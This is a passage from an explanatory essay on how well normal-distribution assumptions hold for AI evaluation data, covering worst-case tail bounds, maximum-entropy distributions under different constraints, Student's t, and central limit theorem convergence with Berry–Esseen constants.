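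Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, reached a similar conclusion using relative entropy, the average of ln(f/φ) under f, which we used above to measure the entropy gap. They considered all distributions whose relative entropy from a reference model is within a chosen limit. However small the limit, some of these distributions have a tail probability of at least a constant divided by the square of the logarithm of the reference model's tail probability. For a normal model, that logarithm is roughly −x²/2, so the tail can fall as slowly as 1/x⁴, which makes the kurtosis infinite.

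Giving more weight to large values when scoring forecasts does not by itself solve the problem. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, note that a fixed threshold still tests a fixed part of the distribution. They instead take only the largest values in a sample, divide each by a high threshold, and let the threshold rise as the sample grows. This can separate tails that fall at different power-law rates, but it doesn't apply to scores that cannot exceed 100%. Forecasters can also check calibration for extreme values specifically, meaning whether those values occur as often as predicted. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of forecasts that pass the standard calibration checks but fail in the tail.

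### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

A bound of 3.8% at five standard deviations may seem too high to be useful. Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, report the criticism that the bound is attained only by "pathological" distributions that rely on an unlimited range of values. They point out that many real quantities have a known minimum and maximum, and derive bounds from this range and the average absolute deviation.

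Knowing that benchmark scores lie between 0 and 100% rarely tightens the bound, because the extremal distribution puts all its probability on the threshold and a point σ/k below the mean. In the example these are 82% and 61.2%, both well inside the range. Replacing the standard deviation with the average absolute deviation doesn't tighten the bound either. For thresholds far above the mean, Roos and colleagues derive a bound equal to half the average absolute deviation divided by the threshold's distance from the mean. If the average absolute deviation is 0.80σ, as for a normal distribution, this bound is 8% at five standard deviations.

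Blanchet and Murthy raise the more serious complaint that the worst case within a relative-entropy neighbourhood can have an infinite expected loss. They call analyses with this result neither useful nor interesting, and recommend other measures of distance between distributions, which allow tails heavier than the reference model's but not extremely so. An evaluator can do something similar with Cantelli's bound by adding and stating an assumption about the distribution's shape.

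The 3.8% bound means that the mean and standard deviation don't rule out a probability that high, not that the probability is estimated to be 3.8%. A short series of runs doesn't rule it out either. If a model scores 82% in one run out of 26, ten runs will miss that score about 68% of the time, and it takes 77 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who puts the probability at 0.00003% instead needs a reason to believe that the tail is normal.

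The bound can be too optimistic when the standard deviation is estimated, because Cantelli's inequality requires the true value. If ten runs all miss the 82% score, the estimate is zero, and the inequality would then rule out any score above the observed mean.

The guarantee that makes the normal distribution least committal, minimax log loss, is itself a worst-case guarantee. An evaluator who cites it to justify the normal therefore cannot consistently dismiss Cantelli's bound merely because it is a worst-case bound. The evaluator can still defend the normal in other ways, such as Jaynes's claim that it represents what the analyst knows.

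Worst-case bounds also have practical uses. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock a seller should order to do best under the least favourable demand distribution with a given mean and variance. Ion and colleagues were interested in the risk that a factory makes products outside their specified limits. They also give an example with two independent quantities of unit variance whose means differ by about 4.9. If both are normal, the one with the higher mean exceeds the other with probability 0.9997. If we assume only that both have a single peak, and that at least one meets a stronger version of that condition, the probability is still at least 0.966, which is high enough for many purposes.

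### Which evaluation decisions depend on the tail

Some tasks in AI evaluation use log loss directly. A forecaster might predict a model's benchmark score before the test and be scored by log loss. An analyst who compares two statistical models of run scores by their likelihood, the probability each gave to the observed data, is also using log loss, with the sign reversed. Grünwald and Dawid mention data compression and Kelly gambling, a betting strategy that maximizes long-run growth, as other clear cases. For these tasks, someone who knows only a mean and standard deviation gets the full guarantee by choosing the normal distribution.

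Confidence intervals depend moderately on the tails. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean misses 5% of values from a normal distribution and 5.3% from a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. It could miss up to 26% of values from an arbitrary distribution, or up to 11.6% from one with a single peak. An evaluator with reason to expect a bell-shaped distribution can therefore use the 95% interval without worrying much about the far tails.

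The choice matters far more when an evaluator has to decide whether a model might exceed a capability level that would require stronger safeguards. Suppose adopting a safeguard causes a loss of 1 unit, and going without it causes a loss of L units if the model exceeds the level. The safeguard is worth adopting if L times the probability of exceeding the level is greater than 1. With the level five standard deviations above the mean, L must be greater than about 3.5 million under the normal model but only about 1,500 under the t model. An evaluator who plans for the worst case would adopt the safeguard once L exceeds 26, or 59 if the distribution has a single peak. At two standard deviations, L must be greater than about 44 under the normal model and 41 under the t model, so the choice between them will seldom change the decision.

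## The premises of the argument, one by one

The normal distribution is the least committal forecast for a given mean and standard deviation only if four premises hold. The error must be able to take any real value. The evaluator must know nothing about the error beyond those two numbers. Both numbers must be finite and exact. The evaluator must also have a reason to measure the error on one scale rather than another, such as in hours rather than in the logarithm of hours. Each premise fails for some quantities in AI evaluation, and the principle of maximum entropy then gives a different distribution, or none.

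### Any real value is possible

By the Lagrange argument given earlier, a maximum-entropy density with a fixed mean and standard deviation has the form e^(a + bx + cx²) on its support. On the whole real line c must be negative, but on a bounded interval it can have either sign. Dowson and Wragg (1973) showed in *Maximum-entropy distributions having prescribed first and second moments* that a bounded interval always has exactly one solution. For a quantity that can't be negative, a solution exists only if the standard deviation is no larger than the mean.

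The table below also draws on Udwadia's *Some Results on Maximum Entropy Distributions* (1989) for bounded intervals and on *Information functionals and the notion of (un)certainty* (2007) for unbounded ones.

| Possible values | What the evaluator knows | Maximum-entropy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded interval | Only the interval | Uniform |
| Bounded interval | Mean | Exponential curve, rising or falling (flat if the mean is the midpoint) |
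| Bounded interval | Mean and standard deviation | e^(a + bx + cx²), with c of either sign |
| Zero and above | Nothing more | None |
| Zero and above | Mean | Exponential |
| Zero and above | Mean, and a smaller standard deviation | Normal curve cut off at zero |
| Zero and above | Mean, and an equal standard deviation | Exponential |
| Zero and above | Mean, and a larger standard deviation | None |
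| Whole real line | Mean | None |
| Whole real line | Mean and standard deviation | Normal |
| Whole real line | Mean, standard deviation and a skewness other than zero | None |

A normal curve cut off at one or both limits is a truncated normal distribution. If the limits are many standard deviations from the mean, the cut makes no practical difference. For run scores with a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the limits of 0 and 100% are 15.5 and 9.5 standard deviations away.

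For a failure rate near zero, cutting off the curve at zero matters a lot. Suppose an evaluator estimates a rate of 3% with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. The solution is a truncated normal, made by cutting a normal curve with a mean of about 1.8% and a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Removing the part below zero raises the mean to 3% and reduces the standard deviation to 2 points. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023), a paper about training search programs to estimate their distance from a goal, gives the formulas that link the uncut curve to a, b and c.

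In the first section's example, the estimate is 2% with an uncertainty of 2 points, so the mean equals the standard deviation and the solution is practically an exponential distribution. The exponential gives no probability to a rate below zero, where the normal model put 16%. It also gives a 0.67% probability to a rate above 10%, about 210 times as much as the normal does.

If the estimate is 1% with an uncertainty of 2 points, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, and there would be no solution if the rate had no upper limit. A solution exists because a failure rate can't exceed 100%, but c is positive, so the density falls steeply as the rate increases from zero and rises again near 100%. The resulting distribution gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000 that the model fails almost every time, though nothing the evaluator knows suggests this. This happens because a tiny probability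 near 100% can produce the stated spread with little loss of entropy, while spreading out the small failure rates enough to produce it would lose much more.

Udwadia solved the case where the mean is the midpoint of the interval, as in the earlier example of bounded errors. For a task with partial credit, scored from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5, the solution becomes U-shaped once the standard deviation exceeds 0.289. At a standard deviation of 0.4, the density at 0 and 1 is about 24 times the density at 0.5. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, which requires half the scores to be 0 and half to be 1.

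A right-or-wrong item has only two possible scores, so the mean determines the whole distribution. If a model answers correctly with probability 0.62, it answers wrongly with probability 0.38, and the standard deviation must be √(0.62 × 0.38), or 0.485. Only one distribution satisfies the constraint, so maximizing entropy doesn't change the result.

### Task times with no maximum

Evaluators often measure how long tasks take people or AI agents, and a few very long tasks can make the standard deviation larger than the mean. For example, a normal distribution with a mean of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 6 hours assigns a 37% probability to negative times.

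No distribution on the positive half-line has the greatest entropy for this mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation is three times the mean, and no density given by the formula above can have a standard deviation larger than its mean. If c = 0, the density is exponential and the two are equal. If c is negative, the tail is thinner and the standard deviation is less than the mean. If c is positive, the area under the curve is infinite, so the formula doesn't give a probability density.

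The entropies still have an upper limit, 1 + ln 2, or 1.693 nats, which is the entropy of an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 hours. Distributions with a standard deviation of 6 can come as close to it as desired. To see how, let most task times follow an exponential distribution and spread the rest evenly over one hour around some much longer time:

| Length of the rare tasks | Share of tasks that are this long | Mean of the other tasks | Differential entropy |
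|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 in 290 | 1.66 hours | 1.525 nats |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 31,000 | 1.97 hours | 1.677 nats |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 3.1 million | 1.997 hours | 1.692 nats |

Every row has a mean of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 6 hours. Moving the rare tasks further out increases the entropy, because fewer of them can produce the same variance and the other tasks can be closer to the ideal exponential. In the limit the rare tasks disappear, leaving an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 2 hours instead of 6.

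Novi Inverardi and Tagliani (2021), in *Stieltjes and Hamburger Reduced Moment Problem When MaxEnt Solution Does Not Exist*, proved that the upper limit on the entropy is always the entropy of the solution without the last constraint, here the standard deviation. They call the distant bump in the density a "small wiggle". In one of their examples, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.05, just over the limit for the standard deviation. They added a third constraint, on the average cube, and raised its value until the entropy was within 0.0001 nats of its upper limit. The curve was almost indistinguishable from an exponential, and the wiggle was visible only on a logarithmic plot. They warn that software can miss the wiggle when it computes areas on a fixed grid of points.

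Their remedy is to accept any density whose entropy is within a chosen tolerance of the limit. They reject two common workarounds, ignoring the standard deviation and imposing an arbitrary maximum. Imposing a maximum produces a solution, but the solution depends heavily on where the maximum is. With a cap of 100 hours, roughly one task in 300 takes close to 100 hours, and with a cap of 1,000 hours, roughly one in 30,000 takes close to 1,000. An evaluator who stops every task at 100 hours has a reason to use that cap, but the cluster of tasks near it still comes from the entropy calculation, not from observation.

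Novi Inverardi and Tagliani note that the choice between their density and the exponential hardly affects probabilities and other averages of bounded quantities. If the entropies of the two densities differ by ε, their probabilities for any event differ by at most √(2ε). For ε = 0.0001 this limit is 1.4 percentage points, which is small for a median task time but too large to be useful for a one-in-a-million event. Averages of unbounded quantities can differ by any amount. For example, the average squared time is 8 under the exponential distribution with a mean of 2 hours, but the stated mean and standard deviation require 40.

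### Only the mean and variance are known

An evaluator with enough runs to estimate a standard deviation may also notice that the errors are lopsided. Skewness measures this as the average cubed deviation from the mean, with each deviation expressed in standard deviations. It is zero for any symmetric distribution for which it exists, and positive if the large errors tend to be upward.

Suppose the evaluator knows that the skewness is 0.5 and that errors can take any real value. The new constraint adds a cubic term to the exponent, so the density would have to be e^(a + bx + cx² + dx³). Kosheleva and Kreinovich explain in *From Normal Distribution to What?* why no density of this form has a skewness of 0.5. If d is positive, the density grows without bound as x increases, and if d is negative, it grows without bound as x decreases. The area under the curve is infinite in both cases, so d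 must be zero, which makes the density normal, with a skewness of zero.

As with excess kurtosis, a tiny distant bump can supply the missing skewness. Placing 5 parts in 10 million of the probability at 100 standard deviations above the mean adds 0.5 to the skewness and only 0.005 to a variance of 1. The upper limit on entropy is therefore the normal distribution's 1.419 nats, and Novi Inverardi and Tagliani found a density with a skewness of 0.5 that comes within 0.001 nats of it. The average fourth power under that density is 14.65, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

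This makes maximum entropy a poor guide to lopsided errors. When an evaluator learns that overestimates tend to be larger than underestimates, the closest thing to a solution is the same symmetric bell curve with a tiny amount of probability far to the right. Real errors with a skewness of 0.5 are more likely to be visibly lopsided near the middle.

Kosheleva and Kreinovich suggest multiplying a normal density by 1 + dx³, or by a longer polynomial that approximates e^(dx³), and replacing any negative values with zero. This can give a usable curve when the skewness is small. No maximum entropy density exists here, although they describe the curve as an approximation to one that becomes as accurate as desired as the polynomial gets longer. This family therefore has to be justified by how well it fits. The same is true of the skew-normal distributions that many practitioners use, which they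 criticize for lacking a convincing justification.

Besides skewness, an evaluator might know that one run in twenty crashes, or that two groups of items have very different pass rates. In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Cheeseman and Stutz stress that the method assumes no significant constraint has been left out, and they see no good reason to believe its predictions without evidence of this.

Completeness depends on the question. In an example from Caticha's *Entropic Inference* (2012), the average energy of a gas is all a physicist needs to predict its temperature, but it's useless for predicting where molecule number 23 will be. Similarly, the mean and standard deviation of a model's errors can be enough to estimate its average score but of little use for predicting its worst run.

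### The mean and variance are finite and known exactly

A mean in the entropy argument is an expected value, a property of the probability distribution, whereas evaluators have sample averages. The usual practice, known as the constraint rule, is to set the expected value equal to the sample average. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (Uffink, 1996), the philosopher Jos Uffink found Jaynes's argument for the rule unsatisfactory and pointed out that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities.

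Suppose a grader gives each of a model's responses a grade of 1, 2 or 3, and the evaluator has seen only one response, which got a 3. The constraint rule then sets the expected grade to 3. The only distribution with that mean gives a 3 every time, so after seeing one grade, the evaluator would have to be certain that every future grade will be 3.

Suppose an evaluator grades eight responses as 1, 2 or 3, giving six of them a 3 and two a 1. If the evaluator fixes only the average grade, 2.5, maximum entropy gives probabilities of about 12%, 27% and 62% to grades 1, 2 and 3. If the evaluator also fixes the average of the squared grades, the probabilities become 25%, 0% and 75%, exactly the observed frequencies. Both calculations follow the constraint rule, and the data don't indicate which averages to fix.

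Caticha agrees that sample averages are not expected values, but blames the way people use the method rather than the method itself. Evaluators who have only data, he argues, know the sample average of every function of the data, including squares and cubes, and have no reason to single out any of them. Maximum entropy then "gives no answer at all". To get an answer, they need to know which quantity is relevant to their question. Caticha separates that knowledge from knowledge of the expected value:

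| | Expected value known | Expected value unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity known to be relevant** | Maximize entropy with this value | Keep the value as a free parameter and estimate it from data |
| **Relevance unknown** | Use the constraint, but with no assurance that the predictions will be good | Ignore the constraint, because it carries no information |

Caticha places most problems in physics in the top right cell, and benchmark runs seem to belong there too. An evaluator who has reason to think the average score matters can use maximum entropy to find a family of distributions, then estimate the unknown parameter with Bayes' theorem. The best estimate of the expected value differs from the sample average by a term that depends on the starting assumptions and shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

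Suppose task times follow an exponential distribution with an unknown rate λ, in tasks per hour, and the evaluator's starting density for λ is proportional to e^(−λ). If three tasks take 2 hours on average, the most probable rate corresponds to a mean of 2 + 1/3 hours, or 2 hours 20 minutes. With 300 tasks, the correction is 12 seconds. Caticha says Jaynes's defence of the constraint rule left this term out and assumed that the averaged quantity was relevant.

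Cheeseman and Stutz account for uncertainty in the constraint value by putting a distribution on it and treating each maximum entropy probability as a function of it. In the eight-response example, the standard error of the average grade is about 0.33. Moving the average by one standard error in either direction changes the probability of a grade of 3 from 62% to 42% or 85%.

Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, similarly starts from the premise that expected values are properties of a probability distribution and that people rarely know them. Analysts commonly respond by giving the unknown mean and standard deviation a distribution of their own and averaging over it. The result is a mixture of normal distributions, which is generally not normal. Brewer shows that this mixture still has a maximum entropy justification, under a different constraint.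 The analyst fixes the whole probability distribution of the sum and the sum of squares of the errors, rather than only their expected values.

A probability is an expected value, so fixing a distribution means fixing many expected values, and the usual maximum-entropy solution applies. The joint density of the errors then depends only on the two totals, as it does for every mixture of normals.

How much maximum entropy adds depends on the number of errors. With a single error, the sum is the error, so the constraint specifies the entire distribution and maximum entropy adds nothing. With a hundred errors, the constraint leaves open how the totals are divided among them, and maximum entropy makes all divisions equally likely. But the analyst still has to choose the distribution of the totals. Brewer notes that working backwards from a desired distribution of the totals is hard, and that in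 practice analysts control it indirectly, by choosing distributions for the mean and standard deviation.

### Student's t from an uncertain variance

Averaging normal distributions over an uncertain variance is also the standard way to derive Student's t distribution. Let x be an error with mean zero, and let w = 1/σ². Given w, the density of x is proportional to

√w · e^(−wx²/2)

Suppose the analyst has an estimate s of the standard deviation, and expresses uncertainty about w by a density proportional to

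w^(ν/2 − 1) · e^(−νs²w/2)

The number ν, the degrees of freedom, is larger when the analyst knows the variance more precisely. Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over all positive w gives

∫ w^((ν + 1)/2 − 1) · e^(−w(νs² + x²)/2) dw

The integral of w^(k − 1) · e^(−Bw) over positive w is proportional to B^(−k). Here k = (ν + 1)/2 and B = (νs² + x²)/2, so the density of x is proportional to

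(1 + x²/νs²)^(−(ν + 1)/2)

This is a Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale s. Far from zero, its density falls in proportion to 1/|x|^(ν + 1), so it has heavy tails even though every distribution in the mixture is normal. Most very large errors come from cases where σ is much larger than s.

For a series of n normal runs and the usual vague starting assumptions, ν = n − 1. The prediction for the next run is centred on the sample mean, with the sample standard deviation s multiplied by √(1 + 1/n) to allow for uncertainty about the true mean. If ten runs have a mean of 62% and a sample standard deviation of 4 points, the probability that the next run scores below 50% is 0.9%. It would be 0.13% if the true mean and standard deviation were known to equal those values. With three runs and the same sample mean and standard deviation, it is 6%.

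All of this assumes that the variance is finite. A sample standard deviation can't confirm that, because any finite set of numbers has a finite one. If the true variance is infinite, the sample standard deviation keeps growing as data accumulate. For a Cauchy distribution, taking a hundred times as many measurements typically makes it about ten times as large. For a Student's t distribution with 1.6 degrees of freedom, near the bottom of the range that Bailey fitted to scientific measurements, the factor is only about 1.8, which an analyst could easily mistake for chance. This problem can arise with task times and costs unless the evaluator imposes a limit, but not with benchmark scores, which are bounded.

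An evaluator who distrusts the standard deviation still has to specify the spread in some way, whether as a value, a range or a distribution. If the mean is the only constraint, no distribution on the whole real line has maximum entropy, because the normal distribution's entropy grows without limit as σ increases.

### The scale is given

Task times could be recorded in hours or as logarithms of hours. If t is the time and y = ln t, the density of t equals the density of y divided by t. Substituting this into the formula for differential entropy gives

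h(t) = h(y) + (average of ln t)

Unlike a change of units, taking logarithms shifts the entropy by a different amount for each distribution, and can change the ranking.

Maximizing entropy can give different probabilities from the same knowledge, depending on the scale used. Suppose an evaluator knows only that a failure rate lies between one in a million and 1. Maximizing entropy over the rate gives a uniform distribution, under which the probability of a rate below 1% is about 1%. If the evaluator uses the logarithm of the rate instead, the distribution is uniform on that scale, and the probability of a rate below 1% is 67%, because four of the six powers of ten in the range lie below 1%.

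With a mean and standard deviation, the scale also determines which averages the evaluator holds fixed. If these are the mean and standard deviation of ln t, the maximum-entropy distribution of ln t is normal. The time itself then follows a log-normal distribution. Its density is a normal density in ln t, divided by t:

f(t) = e^(−(ln t − m)²/2v²) / (t·v·√(2π))

Here m and v are the mean and standard deviation of ln t. This distribution always exists, gives no probability to negative times and has a heavy right tail. If v² = ln 10 and m = ln 2 − ½ ln 10, its mean is 2 hours and its standard deviation is 6 hours, but its median is only 38 minutes. The example that had no solution in hours had the same mean and standard deviation.

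Several distributions with a mean of 2 hours give very different chances of a task that lasts more than a day:

| Distribution | Standard deviation | Probability of more than 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 hours | 0.0006% |
| Normal | 6 hours | 0.012% |
| Exponential, plus 1 task in 290 near 100 hours | 6 hours | 0.35% |
| Log-normal | 6 hours | 0.83% |

The log-normal distribution does not maximize entropy for a mean of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 6 hours. Its entropy in hours is 1.378 nats, lower than the 1.525 nats of the mixture in the third row. It maximizes entropy when the mean and standard deviation of ln t are known instead. Measuring entropy on the logarithmic scale while still fixing the mean and standard deviation in hours does not produce a maximum either, because the evaluator can raise the entropy without limit by spreading probability over ever shorter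 times, such as microseconds and nanoseconds, with almost no effect on the mean in hours.

An evaluator might prefer the logarithmic scale because errors in task times tend to be proportional, so a task that takes twice as long as expected is as surprising as one that takes half as long. That is a good reason, but it depends on a claim about how task times vary that the entropy argument doesn't provide.

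Uncertainty about the spread also has a larger effect on this scale. If the evaluator averages over an unknown v as in the previous derivation, ln t follows a Student's t distribution. The expected task time is then infinite, however many tasks the evaluator has measured, because e^y grows faster than any power of y, while the tail of a t distribution falls only as a power of y. A time limit makes the predicted mean finite, but the mean then depends on the limit.

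Caticha's version of the method picks the distribution with the smallest relative entropy from a starting distribution q. Relative entropy has the same value on every scale, so evaluators who begin with the same q will agree whether they work in hours or in ln t. But they have to choose q first, and a q that is uniform in hours is not uniform in ln t, so q now contains the information about scale.

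### Maximum entropy and Bayesian updating

The constraint rule is part of a longer dispute about whether maximum entropy is compatible with Bayes' theorem. In *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) write that some researchers, including Caticha and the statistician Arnold Zellner, treat Bayes' theorem as a special case of maximum entropy, while others, including the philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld and Brian Skyrms, regard Bayes' theorem as fundamental. Foley and Scharfenaker take the second view and derive maximum entropy from Bayes' theorem. They give each candidate distribution a starting plausibility proportional to e^H, where H is its entropy, and keep only the candidates that meet the constraints.

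Jaynes held that maximum entropy and Bayes' theorem handle different kinds of information. Bayes' theorem requires an event, such as a set of observed scores. A statement that the expected score is 62% describes a probability distribution, not an event, so it can serve as a constraint for maximum entropy but not as data for Bayes' theorem. He also showed that an observed average and an expected value equal to it lead to the same distribution when the sample is large, but an evaluator with three runs has little reason to rely on that result.

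Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised an objection in 1971 that Seidenfeld later explored with a three-sided die. Someone who knows nothing about the die gives each face a probability of 1/3. They also don't know the expected number of spots, r, which could be anything from 1 to 3. For each r, maximum entropy gives a distribution, and averaging these over r should describe the same ignorance. But if all values of r are equally plausible, the average gives the face with two spots a probability of only 23.6%. To get 1/3, they would have to be certain that r is 2.

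Caticha replies that averaging over r assumes the expected number of spots is the relevant quantity, and someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to believe this. Relabelling the faces would lower the probability of a different face. This answers the objection as stated, but it also means that the normal distribution does not follow from knowing only a mean and a standard deviation. An evaluator also needs grounds for thinking that these are the relevant quantities.

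Defenders of maximum entropy have also argued that it is the only method that meets certain requirements of consistency. Caticha's own derivation, for example, requires that two systems believed to be independent stay independent when information arrives about just one of them. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, concluded that the proofs of uniqueness are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He found that a wider class of measures, the Rényi entropies, meets the reasonable part of the requirements too. For a density f and a positive number α other than 1, the Rényi entropy is

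ln(∫ f^α dx) / (1 − α)

It approaches the ordinary differential entropy as α approaches 1. If an evaluator sets the mean to zero and fixes the variance, the Lagrange method now requires f^(α − 1), rather than ln f, to be a quadratic in x. For α = 2/3, f is then proportional to (1 + x²/k)^(−3) for some constant k. This is the Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom that the previous section compared with the normal, and its far tails are much heavier than the normal's.

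## Why averages become normal, and how fast

The central limit theorem offers a separate reason to assume normal errors. Maximum entropy is a rule for choosing a distribution, whereas the theorem is a claim about how often values occur when a quantity is the sum of many separate contributions. Princeton University's online reference *Gaussian Distribution* repeats the physicist Gabriel Lippmann's joke that everybody believes in the normal law of errors because experimenters think mathematicians have proved it and mathematicians think experimenters have observed it.

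An evaluator who knows the mean and standard deviation of an error, but not what produced it, can justify a normal model by maximum entropy but not by the central limit theorem. The theorem can justify a normal model for the average of 1,000 independent answers, even when the evaluator knows far more about each answer than its mean and standard deviation. If averages from many repetitions form a lopsided histogram, either the theorem's conditions don't hold or each average combines too few contributions. According to Jaynes's reply to Feller, the same histogram would not refute a maximum-entropy distribution.

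### What the theorem requires

The central limit theorem concerns the sum of n independent contributions, standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, s. As n grows, the probability that the standardized sum is at most x approaches Φ(x), the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x. The contributions need not be normal or have the same distribution.

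Each contribution must have a finite variance, and none may dominate the total. The Finnish mathematician Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg made the second requirement exact in the early 1920s. For any fraction ε, however small, the share of the total variance that comes from single deviations larger than ε times the total's standard deviation must shrink to zero as the number of contributions grows. Under suitable conditions, the theorem still holds without independence if each contribution depends on its near neighbours but hardly at all on distant ones.

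Jaynes retells an argument from 1941 that shows why the shape of the contributions stops mattering. Vernon Landon, an electrical engineer, had noticed that noise voltages from very different sources looked alike. Suppose the voltage v has density p(v), and a small independent increment ε with mean zero is added. The new density at v is the average of p(v − ε), and for small ε

p(v − ε) ≈ p(v) − ε p′(v) + ½ε² p″(v)

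Averaging removes the middle term, because ε has mean zero. Only the mean square of the increment is left, so its other features have almost no effect. Landon then asked which form of p would keep its shape and change only its variance σ² when such an increment arrived. That requires

∂p/∂σ² = ½ ∂²p/∂v²

If the noise starts at zero, the solution is the normal density with variance σ².

When n contributions are identically distributed, the skewness of their sum is the skewness of one contribution divided by √n, and the amount by which the kurtosis differs from 3 is divided by n. The score on an item that a model answers correctly 1% of the time has a skewness of 9.8. The total score over 1,000 such items has a skewness of 0.31, which is still enough to matter in the tails.

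### How addition raises entropy

The central limit theorem and the maximum-entropy argument both lead to the normal curve, and information theory explains why. If n independent contributions have the same density and a variance of 1, their sum divided by √n, called Yₙ, also has a variance of 1 for every n. Its differential entropy therefore cannot exceed 1.419 nats, the entropy of a normal distribution with that variance.

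In the 1940s Claude Shannon argued that adding two independent copies of a quantity raises its entropy by at least ½ ln 2. Dividing the sum by √2 lowers the entropy by exactly ½ ln 2, so Y₂ has at least as much entropy as Y₁, with equality only if the contributions are already normal. Barron (1986), in *Entropy and the Central Limit Theorem*, proved that the entropy of Yₙ converges to the maximum, which is the entropy of the normal distribution.

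Shannon's inequality covers only doubling, from one contribution to two, then four, then eight. Whether the entropy also rises from two contributions to three remained unknown for decades, because there is no natural way to build a sum of three copies from a sum of two. Artstein, Ball and colleagues (2004), in *Solution of Shannon's problem on the monotonicity of entropy*, proved that the entropy never falls as contributions are added one at a time. They compare this to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease.

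Entropy can rise quickly as contributions are added. A single uniform contribution with variance 1 has an entropy of 1.242 nats. Rescaled to the same variance, the sum of two has 1.396 nats and the sum of three has 1.412, which is within 0.007 of the maximum.

Right-or-wrong items need a different version because, as *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) points out, the differential entropy of a sum of discrete quantities is minus infinity, however many there are. In *Entropy and the discrete central limit theorem*, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2021) use ordinary entropy instead. For the number of correct answers on n items, each with variance σ², they prove that the count's entropy, minus ln √n, approaches ½ ln(2πeσ²) as n grows. They also show that the relative entropy between the count and a suitably rounded normal distribution approaches zero.

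The steady rise doesn't hold in every discrete case. With a 1% success rate, the entropy of the number of successes in n items, minus ln √n, falls from 0.056 nats for one item to −0.248 for two, and approaches −0.889 as n grows.

The two arguments remain distinct despite these results. The entropy rises because independent contributions are added together, and not knowing an error's causes gives an evaluator no reason to think that this has happened.

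### The Berry–Esseen bound

The theorem describes a limit, and no benchmark has infinitely many items. In the early 1940s Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen independently found a bound on the error for finite n. For independent contributions with the same distribution, mean μ and standard deviation σ, let β be the average of |X − μ|³ divided by σ³. If S is their sum, then for every x

|P((S − nμ)/(σ√n) ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Cβ/√n

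The constant C is the same for all distributions. *The Berry–Esseen constant*, an online record of known results, shows the best proven value falling from 0.82 in 1967 to 0.4690 in 2013, the latter proved by Irina Shevtsova. Esseen showed in 1956 that no value below 0.4097 can work, because sums of right-or-wrong items with a success rate of about 42% require a constant arbitrarily close to it. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that 0.4097 is valid for every distribution once n is large enough. The proof guarantees this only from a value of n with about 43 quadrillion digits, so 0.4690 remains the general constant for practical use.

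Evaluators who count correct answers can do better. Schulz (2016), in *The optimal Berry-Esseen constant in the binomial case*, established the best constant for right-or-wrong items, which is 0.4097 for any number of items. Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018), in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, give the formula for β when an item has success rate p:

β = (p² + (1 − p)²) / √(p(1 − p))

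At a success rate of 50%, β is 1, the smallest value it can take for any distribution. At 1% it is 9.85. With 1,000 independent items, √n is 31.6, which gives these results:

| Success rate | Bound with C = 0.4690 | Bound with C = 0.4097 | Largest actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0148 | 0.0130 | 0.0126 |
| 1% | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

At 50% the bound is almost exact. The cumulative probability jumps by 2.5 percentage points at 500 correct answers, and the normal curve passes through the middle of the jump, so it is off by half the jump. Evaluating the normal curve half an item higher, a standard correction, removes nearly all of this error. At 1% the same correction reduces the error from 0.083 to about 0.02, and the remaining error comes from skewness.

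Shevtsova also proved a bound of 0.3031(β + 0.646)/√n, which is tighter for very skewed contributions. For the 1% items it gives 0.101.

The number of items needed for a normal approximation depends on β, so the common rule of thumb of 30 can fail. With 30 items and a 1% success rate, the model gets every item wrong 74% of the time, and the distribution of its average score is far from normal. Halving the bound takes four times as many items. Matching the bound for 1,000 items with a 50% success rate takes about 97,000 items with a 1% success rate. All these figures assume that the items are independent, which may not be true of items that share a passage or a template.

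### The centre converges first

The Berry–Esseen bound puts the same limit on the absolute error in a probability at every x. An error of 0.013 hardly affects a probability of 50%, but if the normal approximation gives one in a million, the bound allows a true probability anywhere from zero to about 13,000 in a million. Even at a 50% success rate, it takes about 170 billion items to bring the bound down to one in a million, which is still as large as the probability being estimated.

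Princeton University gives the same warning, that the theorem typically applies near the peak and may not apply in the tails. Exact calculations for 1,000 items show how much this depends on the success rate:

| Success rate | Event | Actual probability, per million | Normal approximation, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 576 or more correct | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 25 or more correct | 42 | 0.93 |
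| 1% | None correct | 43 | 740 |

Both upper thresholds are about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. At 50%, the normal approximation is good even that far out, although the Berry–Esseen bound can't show it. At 1%, the approximation underestimates the probability of a high count by a factor of 45 and overestimates the probability of a zero count by a factor of 17.

The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér worked out how far from the centre the approximation can be trusted. If the contributions have skewness γ and moderately thin tails, the actual probability of exceeding k standard deviations is roughly the normal probability multiplied by

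e^(γk³/(6√n))

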